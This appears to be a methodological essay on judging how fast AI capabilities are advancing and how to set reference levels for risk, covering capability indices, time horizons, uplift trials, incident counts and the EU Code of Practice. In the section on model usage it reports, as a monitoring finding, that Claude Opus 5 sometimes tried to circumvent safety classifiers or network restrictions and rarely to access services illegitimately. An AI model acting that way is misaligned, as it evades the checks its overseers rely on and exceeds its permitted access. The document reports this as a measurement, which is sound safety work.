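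However, the estimated break came about five months before the first reasoning models. This may be because the equation cannot represent a sudden jump. If capability rose by 10 points a year, jumped by 5 points in a single day, and then went on rising by 10 points a year, two lines that have to meet could only approximate the jump by making the later line steeper. With one year of data after the jump, and the earlier line held at its true slope, the best fit would put the breakpoint six months before the jump and give a slope ratio of 1.44, even though capability rose at the same rate before and after the jump.

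The paper's capability estimates suggest that something like this accounts for part of the 1.95. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 2.28 on its high setting, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 2.65. The frontier therefore rose at about 0.55 units a year between these two reasoning models, 1.6 times the earlier pace. Two models give only a weak estimate of the slope, but the figures are consistent with a one-off gain from reasoning followed by a smaller lasting acceleration. The distinction matters for forecasts because a one-off gain raises all later levels by the same amount, while a steeper slope adds more every year.

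### Which years count as normal

A single straight line fitted to the whole frontier has a slope of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Progress since April 2024 has been 1.95 times as fast as before, but only 1.25 times as fast as this overall average, because the average includes the fast period.

METR's time horizons show the same problem. In the data it published in January 2026, the 50% horizon doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. Growth since 2024 is therefore 2.2 times as fast as the first figure and 1.5 times as fast as the second. If the period since 2024 is itself the reference, there is no acceleration at all. The choice matters even more for predictions, as this example of a model with a 12-hour horizon shows:

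| Reference window | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Expected horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 43 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17.4 times | 209 hours |

If the best model a year later had an 83-hour horizon, it would be almost one doubling above the first trend, exactly on the second, and 1.3 doublings below the third. An analyst using the first trend could report an acceleration, and one using the third could report a slowdown, from the same measurements.

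Ho and colleagues face the same choice in their forecast for October 2028. They extend the overall slope of 0.55 units a year and get a gain of 1.65 units in three years. The slope since April 2024 would give 2.07. By their conversion between capability and time horizons, the steeper slope would raise the forecast horizon from 17 weeks of human work to about 80.

A long reference window includes more models, so its slope is less noisy, but it may average over periods in which different things drove progress. A short window is more relevant to the present, but one unusual model can distort its slope much more easily. When testing whether progress has accelerated, it is most important that the reference window ends before the suspected acceleration starts, because otherwise the analyst compares the fast period partly with itself.

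Even a window that meets this requirement can already reflect an earlier acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.9 uses a reference period from March 2024 to October 2025, nearly all of it after the April 2024 break. If the pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled at that break, their recent progress is nearly four times as fast as it was before April 2024.

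After choosing a reference, the analyst must decide how many models above the line make a new trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, faced this question in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Newer models had exceeded its earlier trend on cybersecurity tasks, but AISI thought it was too early to call this a new trend. This seems right, because the first one or two models above a line could reflect a jump, a steeper slope or chance, and it takes results from later models to distinguish these. A model above the line may still be dangerous, though, so anyone deciding on safeguards should respond to its capability level without waiting to learn the slope.

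### Anthropic's index after Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced its version of the slope-ratio test in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), is calculated from data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

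Anthropic treats each setting of a model as a separate model, then takes the highest-scoring setting and drops any model that doesn't advance the frontier. It sets the break in turn at each of the three models before the newest one and reports all three ratios, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate the breakpoint as part of the fit. Reporting three ratios is better than reporting one because it shows how much the result depends on the breakpoint.

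*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the system card, lists the slopes behind the ratios for Mythos Preview. With a break at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. With a break at Opus 4.5, it rises from 15.5 to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. A break at Sonnet 4.5, one model earlier, gives a ratio of about 2.0.

A pace of 67.4 points a year is hard to take literally. Anthropic's models took 22 months to gain about 31 points, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which anchors the scale at 130, to Mythos Preview in April 2026, at about 161. At 67.4 points a year, they would gain another 31 in less than six months.

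The ratio is large mostly because so little time had passed since the break. We can reproduce the effect by hand using figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line.

If the later line starts on the earlier one at the break and passes through Mythos Preview, then

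slope ratio = 1 + gap / (earlier slope × time since the break)

With a break two months earlier, the old trend predicts a rise of 13.6 × 2/12, or 2.3 points. Mythos Preview rose by that amount plus the gap, or 8.1 points in total, so the ratio is 8.1/2.3, or about 3.6. Earlier breaks spread the same 5.8 points over more time:

| Break before Mythos Preview | Rise predicted by the old trend | Rise including the gap | Slope ratio | Slope ratio if the gap is 4 points smaller or larger |
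|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| 5 months | 5.7 points | 11.5 points | 2.0 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 8 months | 9.1 points | 14.9 points | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.1 |

The gap is the same in every row, about five months of progress at the old pace. The ratio is about 1 + 5/m, where m is the number of months since the break, so it changes with where the break is placed. The gap doesn't, so as long as only one model lies above the line, "five months ahead of trend" is a better description than any of the ratios.

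The last column uses an error of 4 points in either direction, about the width of the interval that Anthropic later published for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's interval was also large because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it. With a break two months back, that error alone could move the ratio from below 2 to above 5.

Unlike the ratios in the table, Anthropic's own ratios don't fall steadily as the break moves back. Its fit also has to account for the models between the break and Mythos Preview, and moving the break changes which models determine the earlier slope. The ratio with the break at Sonnet 4.5 can therefore be slightly higher than the ratio with the break at Opus 4.5.

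The date assigned to each model also affects the result. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but had made an early version available to its staff on 24 February. Moving only this model back by six weeks would put it 7.4 points above the line instead of 5.8. Dating every model by its first internal use would be fairer than mixing the two kinds of date, and would suit a test of how fast the company's own research is progressing. Outsiders rarely know those dates, so the trends they fit also reflect changes in how long companies hold models before release.

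Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the steeper slope will continue. It tested the ratio by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models and by refitting the index with only the data available at earlier dates, but neither check could predict how the next models would score.

### The models that came next

Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the error bars, which seems to support the view that Mythos Preview was a one-off. But Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier. Opus 4.8 was also on trend and had no effect on the ratio either.

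The frontier rule therefore treats evidence unevenly after a jump. Mythos Preview was five months ahead of the old trend, so for about five months a model could match that trend without setting a record. During that time, a model well above the old trend can raise the ratio, but models on the trend cannot lower it.

There is still a good argument for leaving them out. Opus and Mythos are separate classes of model, and Anthropic had not made its most capable class generally available. A weaker model from another class is little evidence of how fast the company's best capability is rising. It would be better to fit a second trend within each class. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 suggest that the Opus class was improving at its usual pace through the spring, while a stronger class raised the frontier.

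In July, Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3). This was nominally the company's highest score so far, but it was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5's 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Opus 5 was also the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic still treated it as a non-frontier model, so the slope ratios did not change.

Under Anthropic's original rule, a model that sets a new high belongs to the frontier. There are reasons to make an exception for Opus 5, because its 0.8-point lead is far smaller than the error in either score and Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model overall. But Anthropic made the exception after the scores were known, and a rule that allows such exceptions leaves room to choose the ratio. It would be safer to require in advance that a new model exceed the record by some margin, or with some probability,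 to count as part of the frontier.

In this case, leaving Opus 5 out probably kept the ratio higher. If Mythos Preview was at 161 in early April, the old line was at about 155 then and would have reached about 159 by late July, roughly 3 points below Opus 5. If the break stays at Opus 4.6 but the data after it cover more than five months instead of two, the hand calculation gives a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 3.6. This estimate is rough because the level of Mythos Preview comes from a chart and Anthropic had recalculated its index in the meantime. Still, the frontier seems to have risen by only a point or so between April and July, which looks more like a jump followed by a pause than a lasting fourfold acceleration. Anthropic also saw no sign of further acceleration in the July result, though it called the picture inconclusive.

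Models from the following months made a one-off jump a less likely explanation. METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic includes models from after July. On the public index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months earlier. With the break placed at Astra, that would be a pace of about 48 points a year, or 3.4 times the usual 14. This ratio is as doubtful as Anthropic's 4.28, because it is also based on only one new model and two months.

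### Keeping the old line or fitting a new one

In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic plotted its newest models against the trend line from before Mythos Preview. Freezing the line this way keeps the baseline from moving, as it would if the line were refitted whenever a new model appeared.

To see how far apart the two get, take a frontier that rises by 13.6 points a year for three years and then by 27.2 points a year, with models arriving at a steady rate and no measurement error. The refitted line is a single straight line through all the models so far:

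| Years since the pace doubled | Newest model's lead over the frozen line | Newest model's lead over the refitted line | Current pace divided by the refitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 points | 7.7 points | 1.7 |
| 2 | 27.2 points | 9.8 points | 1.5 |
| 3 | 40.8 points | 10.2 points | 1.3 |

The lead over the frozen line keeps growing while the faster pace lasts, but the lead over the refitted line almost stops growing after two years, because refitting with each new model moves the line up towards that model.

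The frozen line therefore suits a safety threshold, but after the first few months it would predict the next model's level poorly. A refitted line would predict it better, and a line fitted only to the models since the break would be better still once there were enough of them.

A frozen line also becomes less certain the further it extends. If the line is fitted to eight frontier models spread evenly over two years, again with a typical error of 2 points each, its standard error is about 1.4 points two months after the last model and 3.3 points two years after. A small lead that would be notable soon after the freeze may therefore be unremarkable later, though a lead that keeps growing at 13.6 points a year would still stand out.

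The slope for a fixed reference period can still change, because the scores of old models change whenever the index does. In Anthropic's first fit with the break at Opus 4.6, the earlier line had a slope of 15.7 points a year. In the Opus 4.7 card, the line through Opus 4.6 had a slope of 13.6. Some of the difference may come from fitting one line instead of two, and some from updated data. If the later slope stayed the same, dividing by 13.6 instead of 15.7 would raise the ratio by 15 percent, for example from 1.75 to 2.0. To find out whether a ratio has really changed between two reports, an analyst should recalculate the earlier ratio on the current scale and publish the old and new versions of both slopes.

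## Setting a reference level for risk

A model can be far above the capability trend without causing more harm, and a model exactly on trend can become dangerous when somebody finds a way around its safeguards. It is harder to set a reference level for risk than for capability, because capability is only one of the things that determine risk. For deliberate misuse, the expected harm in a year is roughly

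expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose 5 percent of attempts at some crime succeed without AI, and a new model would raise this to 10 percent for anyone who could use it freely. If the model's safeguards stop nine in ten would-be criminals from using it, the average success rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10, or 5.5 percent, so expected harm rises by a tenth. If all the would-be criminals then learn how to evade the safeguards, expected harm becomes twice what it was without AI, although the model's benchmark scores haven't changed. More people may also attempt the crime once they hear that it has become easier, and potential victims may improve their defences.

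The most severe outcomes are also too rare for a count of them to show how much AI has changed the risk. If a type of disaster happens once in 50 years on average and AI doubles the rate, the chance of a decade without one falls only from 82 to 67 percent. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence against a doubling, and the AI models in use would have changed many times by the end of it.

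Assessors therefore have to set the reference indirectly. They can run a trial in which only some people have access to AI, compare incident counts with those of earlier years, compare a new model with one whose risk they have already accepted, or estimate each step between an attacker and the eventual damage.

### Comparing people with and without AI

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people similar to those they are worried about, give them all the same tasks, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. The control group's success rate without AI is the counterfactual baseline. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

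*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in dual-use biology, meaning skills that can serve both medicine and weapons. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

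The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five people without AI (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial was uninformative on this point because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

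Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But people with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which makes a modest benefit plausible. The upper limit of the interval makes a fivefold or tenfold uplift for novices using these models look unlikely.

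The risk implied by an uplift ratio depends partly on how many people succeed unaided. On a task that 6.6 percent of people complete unaided, an uplift ratio of 1.42 adds about 3 successes per 100 people. On the cell culture task, which 55 percent of the control group completed, the same ratio would add about 23. To estimate harm, an assessor also needs to know how many people would try, which a trial cannot measure.

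The main weakness of an uplift trial is that its results apply to the particular people, models and conditions tested, and the models soon become outdated. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models available when this trial began, is 27 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the public ECI, a gap of nearly two years at the recent pace of progress. The participants were also less skilled at using AI than a determined attacker might become. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, participants did not face some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

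New models arrive faster than anyone can run eight-week trials. Anthropic acknowledges that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable if the new model really is weaker than one the company has tested, but the assessment then depends on comparing the two models.

### What counts as a world without AI

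The control group in the biology trial had the internet but no language models, and it may not fully represent a world without AI. The researchers blocked AI services and the AI summaries in search results, but four of the 76 people still reported using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. This could not have changed the result much. Even if AI doubles the success rate and those four benefited fully, the measured ratio would have fallen only from 2 to 1.9.

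It would be much harder to remove AI's influence from the internet itself. Language models may have written some of the pages that the control group read, and future control groups will probably read more of them. This makes the baseline too high and the measured uplift too low. The researchers also blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post on them. A real novice could ask an expert for help, so in this respect the baseline may be too low and the uplift too high.

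A deeper problem with using "no AI" as the reference for a new model is that someone who can't use that model may use another. Suppose people succeed 5 percent of the time with the internet alone, 9 percent with the best AI model already available, and 10 percent with a new one. The new model doubles their success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only about 11 percent compared with the best existing model. The first comparison suits a government that wants to know how much danger AI has created, while a developer can use the second to see what difference its own release will make.

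### Counting incidents

Incident counts come from the real world, so they can include the effects of safeguards, defences and attackers' choices that a trial leaves out. The assessor defines an incident, counts how many happened during a reference period, and works out how surprising the latest count would be if the rate had not changed.

Suppose there were 8 incidents this year, and the rate used to be 4 a year. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k incidents is

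P(k) = e^(−4) × 4^k / k!

The probabilities of 0 to 7 incidents add up to 95 percent, so the chance of 8 or more is 5 percent. Many analysts would treat a count that high as evidence of an increase.

But this calculation treats the old rate as known exactly. If the 4 is just last year's count, the rate could easily have been 3 or 6. A fairer test is to assume that the rate was the same in both years, so that each of the 12 incidents is equally likely to fall in either year. The probability that at least 8 of them fall in the second year is then 19 percent, so a doubling from 4 to 8 is quite weak evidence of a real change.

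A longer record helps, but clustering can undo much of the gain. If each group of attackers usually hits two victims, 8 incidents are only about 4 independent events.

| Basis for the old rate of 4 a year | Probability of 8 or more incidents with no real increase |
|---|---|
| Rate known exactly | 5% |
| 20 incidents in the previous five years | 8% |
| 4 incidents in the previous year | 19% |
| Rate known exactly, but incidents come in pairs | 14% |

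The most serious problem with incident counts is that they depend on how hard people look, which better statistics cannot fix. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it gave a group of companies access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software, under the name Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI counted publicly recorded vulnerabilities of high or critical severity at 21 notable organisations. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May, and was likely to rise further because vulnerabilities take time to enter the public record.

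The timing suggests that Mythos Preview had something to do with it, but the cause need not be a leap in its ability to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The number of vulnerabilities found is

vulnerabilities found = search effort × vulnerabilities found per unit of effort

If the organisations searched three times as hard in May as in 2025, each unit of effort found only 1.2 times as many vulnerabilities. Nobody has published figures that show how much their search effort changed.

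Epoch AI found some evidence that earlier tools were already good at finding vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they got access to Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This is a hard test, because earlier tools may have left little to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting vulnerabilities, at about seven months ahead of trend, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was less certain.

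The count is also a poor indicator of danger because the vulnerabilities existed before anyone found them. When a company finds and repairs a vulnerability, attackers have one fewer to use. A record number of disclosures could therefore mean that software is becoming safer, provided that users install the repairs before attackers make use of the disclosures. Giving an older and a newer model the same code and budget would show how much models have improved at finding vulnerabilities. Counting successful attacks would be a better way to estimate harm, although that count also rises when investigators look harder.

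New reporting rules can have a similar effect. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they have two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure. If such a rule raised the share of incidents reported from 40 to 80 percent, the number of reported incidents would double even if the actual number stayed the same. An assessor would have to start a new baseline after the rule took effect, or estimate how many incidents went unreported before it.

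Risk also depends on how much a model is used. When Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company, it found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), a rate comparable to that of the older Claude Mythos 5. At a rate of 0.01 percent, a million completions would contain 100 such attempts, and a billion would contain 100,000. If a company uses its models ten times as much, the total can grow tenfold while the rate stays at its baseline.

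### Comparing a new model with an accepted one

A developer can avoid much of this work by choosing a model whose risks it has already judged acceptable and showing that the new model is no more dangerous. The reference level is then whatever risk the older model poses, even if nobody can quantify it.

The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for this comparison. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission notes that its safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models. The procedure starts from a *safe reference model*, which has to meet three conditions:

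1. The developer has completed a full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without this step.
2. The company making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

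A new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. First, the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm. Second, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Third, there is no known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, that would make the new one materially riskier.

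A developer whose model qualifies no longer has to give independent evaluators free access to it for monitoring after release, or publish a summary of its safety report. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the practical argument for such concessions with a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, repeating every test would take up evaluators' time without teaching them much.

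If both models have saturated the benchmarks, the new one may be far more capable without scoring any higher. Measurement error also makes it easy to pass the comparison by luck. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 2 points, so that the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8. If the two scores are equal, there is about an even chance that the new model is stronger. To be 95 percent confident that it isn't, the developer would need its score to be 4.7 points lower. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors, but lets the developer decide how wide.

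Anthropic relied on comparisons of this kind when it released Opus 5. It had judged that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, which is the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic judged its alignment risk to be very low too. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Opus 5 had scored slightly higher on some automated tests in this area, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. Under the Code's procedure, a developer would have to explain why those higher scores did not matter.

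Opus 5 is also an example of why lower capability does not guarantee lower risk. Anthropic found it substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Its cyber safeguards matched those of Fable 5, except that Opus 5 would look for vulnerabilities in source code for all users. This exception is reasonable because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. But a reference level based on capability scores would not reflect this difference in safeguards.

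### How accepted risk can drift upwards

Comparing each new model with the previous one limits each increase in risk but not the total increase. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and each poses 5 percent more risk than the one before. The tests may well be too imprecise to detect such a small difference, so each model passes as similar to the last. After one year the risk is 1.34 times its original level, and after three years it is 2.4 times that level. The three conditions for a safe reference model don't prevent this, because a model that passes the comparison can complete its own assessment and become the reference for the next.

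Verbal ratings can hide gradual increases in risk. If a company used "very low" for any annual probability of catastrophe between one in a million and one in ten thousand, the risk could rise a hundredfold without changing the rating. Developers could at least report whether a new model's risk is higher or lower than that of a fixed earlier model, even when they can't estimate either risk precisely.

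The drift can be faster if companies use each other's models as references. A *marginal-risk clause* allows a developer to judge its model by the risk it adds beyond that of other available models, or to relax its safeguards when a rival offers a similar model without them. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10 percent more risk than its rival's latest model poses. After ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high, although neither company exceeded its own limit. The Code's procedure makes this harder, because few companies know enough about a rival's closed model to use it as a safe reference.

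Marginal risk can also be misleading when nobody is raising the overall level of risk. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, withdrawing any one of them might prevent almost no harm, since its users could switch to another. Each company can then truthfully claim that its own marginal risk is close to zero, even though the five models together cause all of the harm.

There is nevertheless a good case for these clauses. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, strict safeguards on a new one will inconvenience its legitimate users without stopping many criminals. A careful company might also lose customers to a careless one, which could leave the public worse off. The Code applies this reasoning to security against theft. It exempts a model from those requirements if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because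 a thief would gain little by stealing it. Since nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, this comparison should remain valid as long as the exempted model has no dangerous skill that the downloadable one lacks.

The argument is weaker when the rival's model is closed, because its developer can still improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The argument then no longer holds, but the second company's model remains available. Each additional model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to test. If the safeguards on each of five models have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious failure, the chance that at least one set fails is 41 percent.

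Marginal-risk clauses therefore seem reasonable for deciding where extra safeguards would help most, but they should not determine how much risk is acceptable, which requires a fixed reference. The Code partly meets this need by requiring companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to explain why the overall risk is acceptable. But companies write these tiers themselves and can revise them. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports offer another check because they cover all of the company's models at the time of publication, not only the changes since the last release. They would be a good place to compare current risk with the same fixed level each time.

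### Modelling an attack from start to finish

None of these methods produces a level of risk that an assessor could compare with, say, the annual cost of ransomware. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) try to produce one by estimating each part of the expected-harm equation separately. Murray and several co-authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and tested the method most thoroughly on one, in which criminals break into small companies, encrypt their data and demand a ransom.

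The first step is to estimate the annual damage without AI from four factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers took their figures from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed them. To estimate the probability of success, they divided the attack into stages, such as gaining access and moving through the victim's network. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its probability of success is the product of the stages' probabilities, each conditional on success at the stage before.

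When every stage of an attack must succeed, the probabilities of success multiply, so a modest improvement at each stage can have a large overall effect. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 60 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 7.8 percent of the time. If AI raises each stage to 70 percent, the whole attack succeeds 16.8 percent of the time, more than twice as often.

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues assume that any AI the attackers had could not solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks later used to estimate uplift. Most of their data come from the previous two or three years, when criminals used AI less, so the assumption is plausible. It is not certain, however, because GPT-4o could already solve 12.5 percent of the Cybench hacking challenges in May 2024. If criminals were benefiting from AI then, the baseline already includes part of the effect the researchers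 want to measure.

The second step is to ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had AI of a given capability. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers used five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench and another five from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. For each of ten factors, including the stages of the attack, the experts imagined an AI system that could solve all the tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates. The experts then discussed their reasoning and estimated again.

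In the last step, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get the annual damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible results. The invented figures below show how the calculation works:

| Factor | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
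| Probability of success | 5% | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | 1.1 | $550,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | 2.97 | $148.5 million |

Suppose each multiplier has a 90% interval that extends a factor of 1.5 above and below its estimate. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the interval for the expected damage with AI runs from $66 million to $334 million. If an expert who overestimates one factor overestimates them all, the errors compound, and the interval widens to between $29 million and $752 million. The wider interval includes the baseline of $50 million, so it would no longer be clear that AI increases the damage. This is why Murray and colleagues draw all the factors in a given run from the same expert.

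The experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario were very uncertain. They expected AI to increase the total damage, but the mean of the resulting distribution lay above its upper quartile, which happens when a few very high values pull up the average. If the distribution were lognormal, a common shape for products of uncertain factors, its 90% interval would have to run from one-ninth of the median or less to nine times the median or more. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause, and less about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

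Since expert time is scarce, the researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the part of five cybersecurity experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. This difference matters for the other eight scenarios, where the language model estimated the uplift and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

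According to the models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers had included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, which makes this result less informative. They also assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so the results describe the risk without effective safeguards. For some stages, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, no suitable benchmark existed, so the experts had to infer AI's usefulness from its performance on hacking challenges.

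Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. At this stage, the method is useful because two people who disagree about the total can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage, and look for evidence on that point. For example, an uplift trial could supply the multiplier for the probability of success, but the total would still be imprecise. In the invented example with independent errors, knowing that multiplier exactly would narrow the range only from a factor of 2.25 either way to a factor of about 2, because the other three multipliers would still be guesses.

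## Testing how far the answer depends on data and model choices

A mistake in an analysis can shift an estimate as much as new evidence would. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation of time horizons mistakenly included a regularisation penalty. The penalty grew with the square of each AI model's slope, so it made the fitted curves shallower, meaning that success fell more slowly as tasks got longer. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so a shallower curve lengthens its 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. For example, if a model succeeds at 69% of three-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 12 hours with a slope of 0.58, but 15 hours with a slope of 0.5.

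METR found that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to just under 12. The penalty tended to make the horizons of weak models too short, so it also made progress look faster than it was.

After finding one mistake, METR tested how much its results depended on its other choices. Some tests changed the data and others changed the model, and each can reveal problems that the others miss.

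### Resampling the data

METR calculates its published intervals by resampling its tasks and attempts. They often extend a factor of 2 in both directions, and the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Discussing this interval in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Joel Becker of METR said the organization's researchers were "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there".

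METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. Resampling captures part of this uncertainty, but it can only reuse tasks METR already has. None of the tasks in the March suite was longer than 30 hours, so resampling could not show how Opus 4.6 would do on a 60-hour task. The upper limit of 66 hours is extrapolated from the shape of the curve.

Adding tasks can narrow the interval, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. A month earlier, METR had estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that it attributed to limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

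For its capability index, Anthropic repeated the whole fit 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and used the middle 95 percent of the results as its error bars. These error bars are probably too narrow. Any two of the subsamples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would across entirely new sets of benchmarks. For a simple average of n independent benchmarks, each with variance σ², the variance across subsamples of size m is

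(σ²/m) × (1 − m/n)

With m = 0.8n, this is a quarter of σ²/n, the variance of the full average. The spread across subsamples is therefore only half the standard error.

Anthropic's index is not a simple average, but it should have approximately the same problem, and the company doesn't mention correcting for it. If Anthropic calculated its July interval for Claude Opus 5 in the same way, doubling the width would change it from 158–167 to about 154–172. The ends of such an interval are also imprecise, because each depends on only two or three of the 100 refits.

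### Leaving out groups of tasks or benchmarks

Random resampling may not reveal a problem that affects a whole group of tasks, because most resamples still contain much of the group. An analyst can instead remove the group and see what changes.

METR did this with the 15 percent of its tasks that are public, since an AI model might have seen their solutions in training. For most models, the 50% horizon rose or fell by 5 to 10 percent. For Opus 4.6, it fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

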